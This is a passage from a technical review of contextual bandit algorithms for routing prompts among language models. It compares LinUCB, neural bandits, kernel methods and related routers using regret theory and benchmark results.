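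With hidden units, the bonus can also reflect uncertainty about combinations of features. Suppose a specialised model earns 0.8 on long maths questions and 0.2 on everything else. It has answered 100 prompts of each kind except long maths questions, and λ = 1. On a long maths question, LinUCB predicts a reward of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.17. The uncertainty is low because a linear model treats the effects of "long" and "maths" as separate, and the other prompts have already shown both. With α = 1, the specialist scores 0.37, so LinUCB picks any rival that earns 0.7 instead.

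Suppose the network has a hidden unit that is active only on long maths questions. No past answer has involved that unit, so its output weight is as uncertain as it was at the start. The uncertainty from the output weights alone is 1.01, which brings the specialist's score to about 1.2. That is high enough for the router to choose the specialist over a rival whose reward is already well estimated. Hidden units begin with random weights, so a small network may have no unit like this one.

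### Random draws and last-layer methods

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same quantities in an algorithm called NeuralTS. For every model, NeuralTS draws a reward from a normal distribution with mean f(xₐ; θ) and variance ν²λ gₐᵀZ⁻¹gₐ / m, then calls the model with the highest draw. As in LinTS with separate weights, this takes only one random number per model.

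"Neural Thompson Sampling" tested NeuralTS on six classification datasets, treating each class as an arm that earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. When rewards arrived in batches, NeuralTS's regret rose much more slowly with batch size than NeuralUCB's. Both methods' results varied a lot between runs. On the shuttle dataset, NeuralUCB averaged 339 mistakes in 10,000 rounds with a standard deviation of 386, and NeuralTS averaged 232 with a standard deviation of 150.

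Measuring uncertainty only in the last layer takes less compute. The network turns a prompt and a candidate model into the outputs of its last hidden layer, a vector h of perhaps 100 numbers. The router then runs LinUCB or LinTS with h as the features. This is NeuralUCB using only the gradient with respect to the output weights, which is h.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek proposed the Thompson Sampling version, NeuralLinear, in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018), an early comparison of ways to measure a neural network's uncertainty for Thompson Sampling. The paper also covered Gaussian processes (a kernel method) and bootstrapped networks. Bootstrapping trains several networks on random subsets of the data and picks one at random to make each choice. Zhou and colleagues took several experimental settings from that study, including the use of ten bootstrapped networks, each of which includes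 a given data point in its training set with probability 0.8. They write that last-layer methods have had great success in experiments but lack regret guarantees.

Last-layer methods have two weaknesses. They treat the learned features as correct, so if the network gives an unfamiliar prompt nearly the same h as a familiar one, the unfamiliar prompt gets a similarly small bonus. The features also change whenever the network is retrained, so the router has to keep past prompts and recompute the matrix from them.

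### The neural tangent kernel and effective dimension

The regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS depend on how very wide networks behave. When a layer has a huge number of units, each parameter has to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. In the proof for NeuralUCB, the parameters after t requests lie within 2√(t/(mλ)) of their starting values, a distance that shrinks as the width m grows. The gradients then hardly change during training, and fitting the network amounts to ridge regression with the starting gradients as fixed features. Such a regression depends on the inputs only through

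k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′) / m,

which approaches a fixed formula as m grows. This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another.

Both papers prove regret bounds that grow with d̃√T, apart from logarithms. The effective dimension d̃ takes the place of the number of features in LinUCB's bound, and its definition is

d̃ = ln det(I + H/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ),

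where the matrix H holds the kernel for every pair of the TK inputs (one for each request and model). Roughly, d̃ counts the independent directions that the inputs cover. Take 10,000 requests, three models and λ = 1. With a linear kernel and unit-length inputs spread evenly over 26 directions, d̃ is about 18. If the kernel were 1 between an input and itself and 0 between any two different inputs, nothing learned from one prompt would carry over to another, and d̃ would be about 2,000. The product d̃√T would then be 200,000, twenty times the most that a router could lose on 10,000 requests.

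The bounds assume nothing about the true reward except that it is bounded. Instead of assuming realizability, they include the term √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where h is here the vector of true expected rewards. This term is large when inputs that are similar under the kernel have very different expected rewards. The proofs also require H to be invertible, which it is not if two users send the same prompt.

The proofs require networks far wider than any real one. One condition in the NeuralUCB proof requires the width m to grow at least as fast as T⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 requests, before constants and other factors. The corresponding condition for NeuralTS contains T¹³, or 10⁵². The experiments used 20 or 100 hidden units. Zhou and colleagues say their condition is probably much stricter than necessary, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and experiment to the limits of current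 theory.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the theory describes a different training regime from the one in which NeuralUCB performs better. They compared ordinary NeuralUCB with a version that keeps the gradients fixed at their starting values, as the theory assumes. The ordinary version had lower regret, so part of its advantage came from features that changed during training, which the proof does not cover.

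### Objections and repairs

Even for a network of the required width, the regret bound may be too weak to be useful. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) showed that for some prompts and rewards, the bounds of both NeuralUCB and NeuralTS grow at least in proportion to T. A router could satisfy such a bound while making mistakes at the same rate forever. This result does not show that the algorithms' actual regret grows that fast. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) lists as a known issue that d̃ can grow at least as fast as √T, which also makes the bound grow at least in proportion to T.

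Kassraie and Krause had already partly fixed this in 2022 with SupNeuralUCB, a modified algorithm that *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) reviews. SupNeuralUCB's regret bound grows with √(ΓT) rather than Γ√T, where Γ is a complexity measure similar to d̃. If Γ grows like √T, the old bound is proportional to T, but the new one is proportional to T^(3/4), which guarantees that average regret per request still falls to zero.

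Deb and colleagues removed the effective dimension altogether. Their algorithm NeuSquareCB has no bonus and no matrix. It uses the network's predictions to set the probability of calling each model other than the predicted best at

1 / (K + κ · predicted gap),

and gives the remaining probability to the predicted best. The setting κ controls how quickly the probability falls as the gap widens. In the three-model pool, with κ = 100 and accurate predictions, Llama would get 6% of requests, Mistral 26% and Gemini 68%. Regret grows with √(KT), apart from logarithms, even if an adversary picks the prompts.

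The proof still needs a very wide network and small random perturbations to the network's output, though the main experiments left out the perturbations. Those experiments used six classification datasets, and every 500 rounds the researchers made the data harder by drawing more examples from the class with the lowest accuracy. NeuFastCB, a variant of NeuSquareCB with a different loss function, had lower regret on all six datasets than the older NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, which performed erratically.

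The 2025 paper on ensemble sampling instead addresses the computational demands of exploration. The method keeps several networks and acts on one picked at random, as bootstrapping does, so it needs no gradient matrix. The paper gives what it describes as the first high-probability regret bound for ensemble sampling with neural networks, but the bound still depends on d̃.

### Memory and computation

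The matrix Z has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is much larger than LinUCB's matrices. The table shows how many numbers each method stores to measure uncertainty for three models. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Method | 26 features | 384 features |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, one matrix per model | 2,028 | 442,368 |
| NeuralUCB, full matrix | 62 million | 13 billion |
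| NeuralUCB, diagonal only | 7,900 | 115,300 |
| Last layer only, shared matrix | 10,201 | 10,201 |

At eight bytes per number, the full matrix takes 0.5 gigabytes of memory with 26 features and 106 gigabytes with 384. Scoring one model takes about as many multiplications as the matrix has entries, so with 26 features NeuralUCB needs about 62 million, compared with 676 for LinUCB.

Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of Z in their tests on real data, and Zhang and colleagues did the same. This takes less memory than LinUCB when there are many features, but it can distort the bonus badly. For example, if a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 7,900 parameters, then after 100 identical prompts the full matrix gives an uncertainty of 0.10 (with λ = 1 and without dividing by m), while the diagonal gives 0.99, barely below the starting value of 1.

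The diagonal approximation can also understate the uncertainty for an unfamiliar prompt. If every past gradient was (1, 1)/√2, the full matrix leaves the uncertainty for (1, −1)/√2 at 1, because no answer has tested that combination. The diagonal lowers it to 0.14 after 100 answers. Real gradients are less regular than these, but the regret bounds do not cover the approximation because they assume the full matrix.

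Retraining is the other large computation, and LinUCB has no equivalent. In their tests on real data, Zhou and colleagues retrained the network every 100 rounds after the first 2,000. Each retraining took 1,000 steps, with 500 stored examples per step. That is 500,000 gradient calculations per retraining, or 5,000 for every new answer. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS took two to three times as long as the same network with occasional random choices in place of a bonus, and bootstrapped networks often took more than five times as long. A router can retrain in the background, so most of this work need not delay a request.

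### More settings to choose

LinUCB has two main settings, α and λ. A neural bandit adds choices about the network's size, the learning rate, when and how much to retrain, and what to keep in the replay buffer, which stores the past prompts and rewards used for retraining. The table compares two general tests with Tsai and Tran's router.

| Setting | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tsai and Tran |
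|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty covers | All parameters, diagonal only | All parameters, diagonal only | Last hidden layer |
| Learning rate | Best of eight, 0.0002 to 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Each retraining | 1,000 steps | 100 steps | 5 passes over the buffer |
| Multiplier on uncertainty | Best of four, 0.01 to 10 | Best of five, 0.00001 to 0.1 | 1 |

Predictions stay fixed between retrainings, even though the bonus keeps shrinking, so a long interval means new rewards take longer to affect them. Frequent retraining takes more compute, and training for too long on few answers can make the network fit their noise. A full replay buffer keeps evidence about rare kinds of prompt, but also results from before a provider changed a model.

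Zhou and colleagues searched four values of λ, eight learning rates and four bonus widths, or 128 combinations, and reported the best result. For LinUCB they searched four values of α. An operator with live traffic cannot replay the same month 128 times to find the best combination. A poor learning rate also makes the predictions themselves wrong, which a wider bonus can't fix.

### Kernel methods as a middle course

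A kernel bandit predicts non-linear rewards without training a network. The operator picks a kernel k that measures the similarity of two prompts, and the router predicts from the rewards of similar past prompts. The matrix M contains the similarity of every pair of prompts that a model has answered, r lists the rewards, and k_y lists the similarity of each past prompt to the new prompt y. The prediction and the uncertainty are

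μ̂ = k_yᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹r and σ̂ = √((k(y, y) − k_yᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹k_y) / λ).

With the inner product yᵀy′ as the kernel, these formulas give the same predictions and bonus as LinUCB. The cubic kernel (1 + c yᵀy′)³ covers every product of up to three features, including "maths" times "long". The radial kernel exp(−‖y − y′‖²/2s²) treats prompts as similar if their embeddings are within about s of each other. Like LinUCB, a kernel method has an exact solution, so it needs no learning rate or retraining schedule.

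*PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2024) applies this idea to choosing among generative models. PAK-UCB fits a separate kernel regression for each model and calls the model with the highest μ̂ + ησ̂. The regret bound for a modified version grows as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound still assumes realizability, but the true reward can be any function the kernel can represent, including many non-linear ones.

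Computation and memory use grow with traffic because M has a row and a column for every answer. If three models have each answered a third of 100,000 requests, their matrices hold 3.3 billion numbers. Hu, Leung and Farnia therefore approximate the radial kernel with random Fourier features. They draw D random vectors w once and replace each prompt y with the 2D numbers cos(wᵀy) and sin(wᵀy), divided by √D. A linear regression on these numbers approximates the kernel regression. Most of their experiments used D = 200, giving 400 features and 160,000 matrix entries per model, however long the router runs. In one test, 2,000 choices took about 10 minutes with the exact kernel and less than 2 with the approximation. Because the random vectors stay fixed, the router could also use LinUCB's fast update for each answer.

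One of the tests on language models was choosing between o3-mini and Deepseek-Chat for Sudoku puzzles. On puzzles with more than 15 blank squares, o3-mini solved 70.8% and Deepseek-Chat 50.4%. On easier ones, Deepseek-Chat solved 93.6% and o3-mini 86.9%. The version with random features had the best results of all the methods tested. A linear function of the number of blanks could also capture a reversal like this, so the reversal alone does not require a non-linear model.

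One baseline was a LinUCB that took the prompt embedding and a model label as inputs and used the same weights for every model. With shared weights, the prompt features add the same amount to every model's predicted reward, so PAK-UCB's advantage over this baseline shows the benefit of predicting each model's reward separately, not of using a kernel.

Unlike a network, a kernel does not learn which features matter. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, NeuralUCB had lower regret than a UCB method with a radial kernel. To save time, however, they stopped adding data to the kernel method after 1,000 rounds, while NeuralUCB kept learning for up to 15,000. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a kernel method would perform if it used all its data.

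### A neural router on RouterBench

Tsai and Tran call their router NeuralUCB, but its bonus uses only the last hidden layer. In the replay test described earlier, which split 36,497 RouterBench prompts into 20 slices, the router chose among 11 models. The network receives the prompt's embedding, some auxiliary features, a label for the prompt's domain and a learned vector for the candidate model. It predicts the reward, which is quality discounted for cost. All 11 models share one uncertainty matrix, so an answer from one model also reduces the uncertainty about others that the network represents similarly.

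A second branch of the network acts as a gate, estimating from the prompt whether exploration would help. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the router adds the bonus to each prediction; otherwise it calls the model with the highest predicted reward. When the router retrains after each slice, it also rebuilds the matrix.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tsai and Tran's router | 0.59–0.61 |
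| Cheapest model | 0.51–0.53 |
| RouteLLM-BERT | 0.35–0.36 |
| Random choice | 0.31–0.33 |

The router spent about 33% as much as a reference that picks the highest-quality choice, but its answers were noticeably worse. Tsai and Tran found that for many prompts the highest-quality choice already earned the highest reward, which limits how much routing can gain. A larger text encoder did not help. Of the four they tried, the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was one of the two best and multilingual-e5-large-instruct was the worst.

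RouteLLM-BERT is a weak comparison here because it chose between only two models, the ones with the highest and lowest average reward in the pool. The better of the two must have an average reward at least as high as the cheapest model's, so always calling the better one would have scored above 0.5. The paper does not report the score for that fixed choice, which is the natural baseline for any router. Real requests also would not include the domain label, which identifies one of 86 domains.

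The experiment includes no LinUCB or Thompson Sampling baseline, so it cannot show that the network helped. It also never tests the router without its bonus or without its gate. LinUCB with the same embedding and domain labels might have scored as well, and so might the same network with no exploration.

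## Does a linear reward model suffice?

When rewards depend on combinations of features, more data does not correct a linear model's errors. A neural network can avoid those errors, but it has more parameters to estimate, so its predictions are noisy when it is trained on few answers. Which method routes better depends on whether the linear model's error from having the wrong form is larger than the network's error from having too little feedback.

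Researchers disagree about whether a linear reward model suffices. Tsai and Tran chose a neural network because LinUCB assumes linear rewards, and *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* calls the assumption restrictive, especially when requests shift between domains. Two studies compared linear and non-linear methods under bandit feedback, and their results conflict.

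### How much feedback a flexible model needs

When least squares fits d weights to n answers, noise causes a typical prediction error of about σ√(d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of rewards around their mean. Suppose a router uses 26 features, one of them a constant, and a pretrained model answers 80% of prompts correctly, so that σ = 0.4. A quadratic reward model uses the product of every pair of features and has 351 weights. The last column shows how large the linear model's error from assuming the wrong form must be before the quadratic model predicts better.

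| Answers from the model | Linear: error from noise | Quadratic: error from noise | Break-even error from the wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.237 | 0.228 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

In the earlier example with long maths questions, the linear fit was off by 0.15 on every kind of prompt. A quadratic reward model would do worse than that after 1,000 answers and better after 10,000. But under bandit feedback, each pretrained model answers only its share of the requests. If eleven models share requests equally, collecting 10,000 answers from each takes 110,000 requests, compared with 10,000 under full feedback. Running both methods with both kinds of feedback therefore helps to separate the two errors.

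### Three benchmarks, one set of features

Sridhar and colleagues did this on RouterBench, SPROUT and Open LLM Leaderboard v2. They varied the cost weight ρ from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 50 and averaged the rewards within low (up to 300), medium, and high (800 and above) ranges. They ran each online method ten times with the data in different orders, using the same prompt features for all of them.

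Besides LinUCB, LinTS and NeuralUCB, Sridhar and colleagues tested ε-greedy, which fits a linear regression and occasionally picks a random model. They also tested their own method, CABS-D, and built their own versions of MixLLM and BaRP. BaRP, from *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses policy gradient to train a neural network that outputs a probability for each model. Training raises the probability of choices that received above-average reward and lowers the probability of those that received less. CARROT and the nearest-neighbour router learned from full feedback in advance and did not change during the test.

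| Method | Open LLM: low | medium | high | RouterBench: low | medium | high | SPROUT: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.382 | 0.293 | 0.189 | 0.451 | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.587 | 0.447 | 0.386 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.405 | 0.219 | 0.127 | 0.592 | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.720 | 0.603 | 0.502 |
| CARROT | 0.512 | 0.310 | 0.195 | 0.646 | 0.482 | 0.396 | 0.762 | 0.569 | 0.456 |
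| ε-greedy | 0.454 | 0.254 | 0.115 | 0.606 | 0.517 | 0.475 | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.566 |
| LinUCB | 0.488 | 0.285 | 0.182 | 0.628 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.611 |
| LinTS | 0.502 | 0.297 | 0.182 | 0.651 | 0.573 | 0.538 | 0.763 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| NeuralUCB | 0.449 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.709 | 0.627 | 0.550 |
| MixLLM | 0.433 | 0.290 | 0.184 | 0.636 | 0.559 | 0.499 | 0.727 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
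| BaRP | 0.482 | 0.293 | 0.188 | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.425 | 0.738 | 0.637 | 0.625 |
| CABS-D, linear | 0.533 | 0.323 | 0.195 | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.663 | 0.627 |
| CABS-D, neural | 0.528 | 0.329 | 0.196 | 0.664 | 0.576 | 0.537 | 0.743 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
| LinUCB, full feedback | 0.563 | 0.360 | 0.235 | 0.684 | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| NeuralUCB, full feedback | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.239 | 0.670 | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.773 | 0.684 | 0.625 |
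| Best single model (calculated) | 0.459 | 0.301 | 0.223 | 0.619 | 0.545 | 0.481 | 0.757 | 0.621 | 0.574 |

LinUCB earned more reward than NeuralUCB in eight of the nine columns, including all six for Open LLM Leaderboard and SPROUT, where their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The intervals overlap in all three RouterBench columns. LinTS beat NeuralUCB in all nine columns. It also beat LinUCB in eight, once by only 0.0005, but their intervals are separate only on RouterBench.

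The last row, calculated from each model's average score and cost in the same study, gives the reward from always calling the best single model for that column. It leaves out clipping, which could only raise the figure. NeuralUCB fell below this figure in six columns, LinUCB in three and LinTS in two. The fixed choice has the advantage of hindsight, since it requires already knowing which model is best. But a router that scores below it has gained nothing overall from reading the prompts, so NeuralUCB's problem here is more basic than failing to capture subtle combinations of features.

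Tuning may account for some of that trouble. Sridhar and colleagues gave the neural methods 64 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.001 and a ridge penalty of 0.001 on every benchmark, and the linear methods a ridge penalty of 10. They describe tuning a setting separately for each benchmark only for ε-greedy. NeuralUCB might have done better after a search as wide as the one Zhou and colleagues ran, though few operators could run such a search on live traffic. The MixLLM scores are also uncertain, because its code and domain groups are not public, so Sridhar and colleagues had to leave the groups out.

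In this test, LinUCB and LinTS are linear only in the features they receive. A small network, trained offline on top of a text encoder, turned each prompt into 128 numbers for the bandit algorithms, and LinUCB and LinTS learned one more linear layer online. The results show that this last layer worked better when it was linear, but not that reward is a linear function of an off-the-shelf embedding.

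### Separating the form from the feedback

Averaged over the nine columns, LinUCB earned 0.518 and NeuralUCB 0.490. With full feedback, where they saw every model's reward, they earned 0.575 and 0.562. The linear method gained 0.058 and the neural one 0.073, which cut the linear method's lead from 0.028 to 0.013. One would expect the lead to shrink if scarce data hurt the network more. The full-feedback versions also did not explore, so part of the improvement comes from no longer using requests for exploration.

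With full feedback, the linear version still led in six of the nine columns, and the neural version led in the other three by at most 0.0043. If the linear form had been a serious handicap, the network should have pulled ahead once it was trained on every reward. A network with a hidden layer can closely approximate a linear function, so its remaining deficit must come from its settings, its training or the amount of data. A better-trained network might still capture non-linear effects that this one missed.

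Sridhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in place of mDeBERTaV3-base. The table shows LinUCB's average lead over NeuralUCB, so a negative number means NeuralUCB did better.

| Encoder | Feedback | Open LLM | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | Chosen model only | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.047 |
| mDeBERTa | All models | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
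| MiniLM | Chosen model only | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.112 |
| MiniLM | All models | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.075 |

With MiniLM, LinUCB led in seven of the nine columns under bandit feedback, and the linear version led in five under full feedback. The network's largest advantage was on RouterBench at high cost weights, where it earned 0.463 with full feedback and the linear version earned 0.424. Under bandit feedback, its advantage in that column fell from 0.039 to 0.020. So a non-linear model can help with some features when it has enough data.

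On RouterBench, changing the encoder mattered more than the choice between LinUCB and NeuralUCB. It lowered LinUCB's average reward by 0.071, while the two algorithms differed by no more than 0.005 with either encoder. On SPROUT, the change hardly affected LinUCB's average reward.

### Filling in the missing rewards

CABS-D tries to recover some of the value of full feedback without calling extra models. It relies on a small network trained in advance on data that include every model's result. Suppose the router calls model i and observes a score yᵢ. For another model j, the network predicts the difference δ̂ⱼ between j's score and yᵢ, as well as j's cost ĉⱼ. The substitute reward for model j is

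sⱼ = yᵢ + δ̂ⱼ − ρĉⱼ.

If GPT-4 fails on a prompt, for example, the network may predict that a weaker model would have failed too, so the router learns something about the weaker model without paying to query it.

These predictions can be wrong, so CABS-D runs two learners. One uses only the observed rewards. The other also uses the predictions, after subtracting a running estimate of each model's average prediction error. CABS-D mixes the two learners' choices and shifts weight towards the one with the smaller estimated losses. If the router gets accurate predictions for m models per request, the main term of the regret bound falls from √(dKT) to √(dKT/(m + 1)), ignoring logarithms. If the predictions are poor, the bound returns to about the usual rate.

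The linear version earned more than LinUCB and LinTS in all nine columns. Its average of 0.546 is halfway between LinUCB's averages with bandit and full feedback. It also beat the neural version in seven columns, which adds to the evidence that a linear model was enough for these features.

Much of the improvement depended on which predictions CABS-D used. By default, it keeps only those unusually far from the observed score. When Sridhar and colleagues instead used the predictions for every other model on RouterBench, CABS-D earned 0.643, 0.545 and 0.519 at low, medium and high cost weights, less than LinTS earned in each case. The filter seems to matter because most predictions add error without much information.

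CABS-D held up well when the researchers deliberately corrupted its predictions. They lowered the predictions for the better half of the models by 0.2, raised those for the worse half by 0.2, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At low cost weights, CABS-D's average regret rose from 0.214 to 0.246, still below LinUCB's 0.261. A version that pools real and substitute rewards in a single learner did worse than LinUCB under the same corruption.

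The comparison favours CABS-D in one respect, because its predictions draw on full-feedback data from the start. LinUCB uses the features learned from that data but not the predictions. A fairer test would also give LinUCB starting weights fitted to the same data, but the study does not include this baseline.

### A large gap that linearity doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about linear models. They trained BaRP on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and Natural Questions (real search queries), and tested it on unseen prompts from the same five sets. The context combined a MiniLM embedding with the user's preference between quality and cost. The reward was

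r = w_q q − w_c min(c/τ, 1),

where q is the score, c the cost, τ a cap on cost, and w_q and w_c the preference weights, which add up to 1.

During training, new preference weights were drawn for each prompt. One test compared learning methods by replacing policy gradient with LinUCB, LinTS or ε-greedy, each with a linear reward model. A separate test kept policy gradient and changed the decision head, the part of the network that turns the context into a score for each model. The table combines the two tests, both at equal preference weights.

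| Learning method | Form | Average score | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Linear | 0.617 | $0.00044 |
| LinTS | Linear | 0.643 | $0.00046 |
| ε-greedy | Linear | 0.656 | $0.00056 |
| Policy gradient | Bilinear head | 0.732 | $0.0006 |
| Policy gradient | Linear head | 0.740 | $0.0007 |
| Policy gradient | Two-layer network | 0.743 | $0.0007 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.743 and the first three rows to the linear reward model, and conclude that routing needs a non-linear policy. Their test of decision heads contradicts this. Replacing the two-layer network with a linear head lowered the score by 0.0036, less than 4% of the network's 0.100 lead over LinTS. A router with a linear head picks a model by comparing linear scores, as LinUCB does when its bonus is small. A good linear routing rule therefore exists for these features, but the linear bandit methods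 did not find it.

Linearity could still have hurt LinUCB and LinTS indirectly. They fit the size of each reward, while policy gradient only has to put the right model first. If rewards are not linear, least squares can rank two models wrongly even when other linear weights would rank them correctly. The preference weights are another source of misfit, because the reward multiplies them by quality and cost, and a linear model has no such products. This second error should mostly disappear at equal weights, where the researchers tested. If preferences are uniform and independent of the prompt, a model that adds separate effects for prompt and preference can be exact at that midpoint.

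The amount of training is a more likely explanation. BaRP made 100 passes over its training prompts and sampled a model again on each pass, so it could see several models' rewards for the same prompt. This is much closer to full feedback than a live service can get, because a live service receives each request once. Wei and colleagues don't state how many passes the linear methods made or how they set those methods' exploration. If the linear methods saw each prompt once, the comparison mostly measures the value of extra feedback.

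The score also leaves out cost, although every method trained on a reward that included it. Policy gradient spent about 50% more per request than LinTS. Ignoring the cap on individual requests, its lead of 0.100 in score and its extra cost of $0.00024 cancel out at τ = $0.0024. With a smaller τ, LinTS would have earned the higher reward, and choosing cheaper models would have been correct under the training objective. The paper doesn't give τ, but GPT-4 costs about $0.0032 per request on RouterBench, so a τ of roughly that size is plausible.

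Sridhar and colleagues adapted BaRP to their own reward, which makes the results more comparable. LinTS beat BaRP in seven of nine columns with mDeBERTa features, but BaRP won five of nine with MiniLM, the encoder that Wei and colleagues used. On this evidence, neither method is reliably better, and policy gradient has no lead close to 0.100 across the benchmarks.

### Plain embeddings and full feedback

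Sridhar and colleagues trained their features in advance, so we also need to know whether linear models work on ordinary embeddings. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, tested this with full feedback, so the routers did not need to explore. They used embeddings from BERT, an older text encoder that Li did not adapt to routing. Li varied the weight on cost and measured the area under each router's quality-cost curve, scaled to a maximum of 100.

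| Router | Average over ten text tests | RouterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 53.14 | 77.68 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 52.68 | 77.22 |
| Graph neural network | 51.82 | 76.87 |
| Neural network | 51.71 | 77.08 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 49.23 | 74.22 |

Linear regression beat the ordinary neural network on all ten tests, though by only 0.6 points on RouterBench. The nearest-neighbour rows suggest that the nearest-neighbour router did poorly in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison because it averaged only three neighbours.

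Li also checked the objection about shifting domains by training routers on one RouterBench dataset and testing them on another, over 36 pairs. The linear router's score fell by 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the neural network and 2.6 for 100 nearest neighbours. Flexible models have more freedom to fit patterns that hold only in their training domain.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on accuracy alone, using five benchmarks and six encoders. LinUCB trailed a neural network by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on four benchmarks and by 6.9 points on RouterBench (73.4% against 80.3%). This is the strongest result against LinUCB among these comparisons, but it is hard to attribute to linearity, because CARROT, kNN and most of the other routers are designed to learn from every model's answer to each query, while LinUCB is designed to learn from only one.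 On the same RouterBench data, Li's linear regression with full feedback did slightly better than a neural network.

More importantly, the other routers performed similarly. The five best differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while the best configuration on each benchmark remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle. Lu and colleagues argue that this is because routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and seldom learn which will succeed on a particular hard prompt. When few models could answer a prompt, the routers still favoured the same strong models.

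To see whether more powerful training would help, they expanded one training set from 23,000 to 302,000 prompts, used a larger encoder and trained the encoder together with the router. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points across eight routers, but the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with a fixed encoder reached the same average accuracy on the larger dataset. If all of these routers have so little information about individual prompts, a non-linear reward model would improve little on a linear one.

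Part of the oracle's lead comes from luck, as the earlier WinoGrande example showed. Lu and colleagues tried to measure how much by asking each model ten times and taking the majority answer, and about 93% of the lead remained. Majority voting removes luck that varies between attempts, but a model that consistently prefers the right option without knowing the answer still counts as correct.

### Choosing the features

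An encoder's training seems to matter more than its size. Wei and colleagues tried three fixed encoders while keeping BaRP's policy gradient and network head.

| Encoder | Numbers in the embedding | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 0.743 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.723 |
| E5-large-v2 | 1,024 | 0.742 |

The best and worst encoders differ by 0.021, almost six times the difference between the linear head and the two-layer network. MiniLM and E5 learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together, while BERT learned to predict missing words. Wei and colleagues suggest this makes BERT's embeddings less useful for routing. Lu and colleagues found smaller effects. Across their six encoders, router accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.65 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

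An operator also has to decide how many embedding dimensions to keep. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) ran LinUCB on text embeddings with 2 to 768 dimensions. The arms were labels for questions and bank customers' complaints, and choosing the right label earned a reward. With 2 to 16 dimensions, LinUCB learned quickly but levelled off at low accuracy. It took longer with more dimensions but reached higher accuracy. Some of the embeddings were Matryoshka embeddings, which pack the most important information into the first few dimensions so that a user can cut off the rest.

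Berdica and colleagues describe the number of dimensions as a way to control exploration. LinUCB's formula partly explains why, because at the same α the bonus is smaller with fewer features, as the earlier comparison of 384 and 26 features showed. An operator who changes the number of dimensions should therefore recheck α.

Their study also includes a simulated film-recommendation task in which the researchers chose the reward formula. LinUCB had lower regret than a kernel method on five of six formulas, including three non-linear numerical ones. On one of those three, LinUCB's regret kept growing linearly, as expected from a model of the wrong form, but it still ended at 182, compared with 315 for the kernel method. Over a short run, a flexible method can incur more regret while learning than a linear method incurs from having the wrong form.

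These arms were labels and films, so the best dimension for routing may be different. Only one label earns a reward, whereas language models often answer the same prompt equally well, which makes their differences harder to learn. Measurements on routing data suggest that a small number of dimensions could be enough. Li estimated that BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings of RouterBench prompts vary in only about 2 to 28 independent directions. Taberner-Miller's 26 features are near the top of that range, and the 424 in Bao and colleagues' router are far above it.

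## Optimism, random draws or almost no exploration

Two routers that fit the same linear regression can still choose different models because they explore differently. On Sridhar and colleagues' benchmarks, ε-greedy earned 0.480 on average and LinTS earned 0.531, with LinUCB in between. The difference between ε-greedy and LinTS is almost as large as LinUCB's gain from full feedback.

A greedy router does no deliberate exploration and always calls the model with the highest predicted reward, as LinUCB does when α is zero. Some tuned routers come close, such as Taberner-Miller's, with an α of 0.01. The argument for greedy choice is that exploration gives some users worse answers, and varied prompts may produce enough data without it. If one model looks best on maths and another on law, ordinary traffic already produces data on both.

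### When varied prompts do the exploring

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that this argument can be right. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a number λ₀ > 0 such that for every vector u,

the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀.

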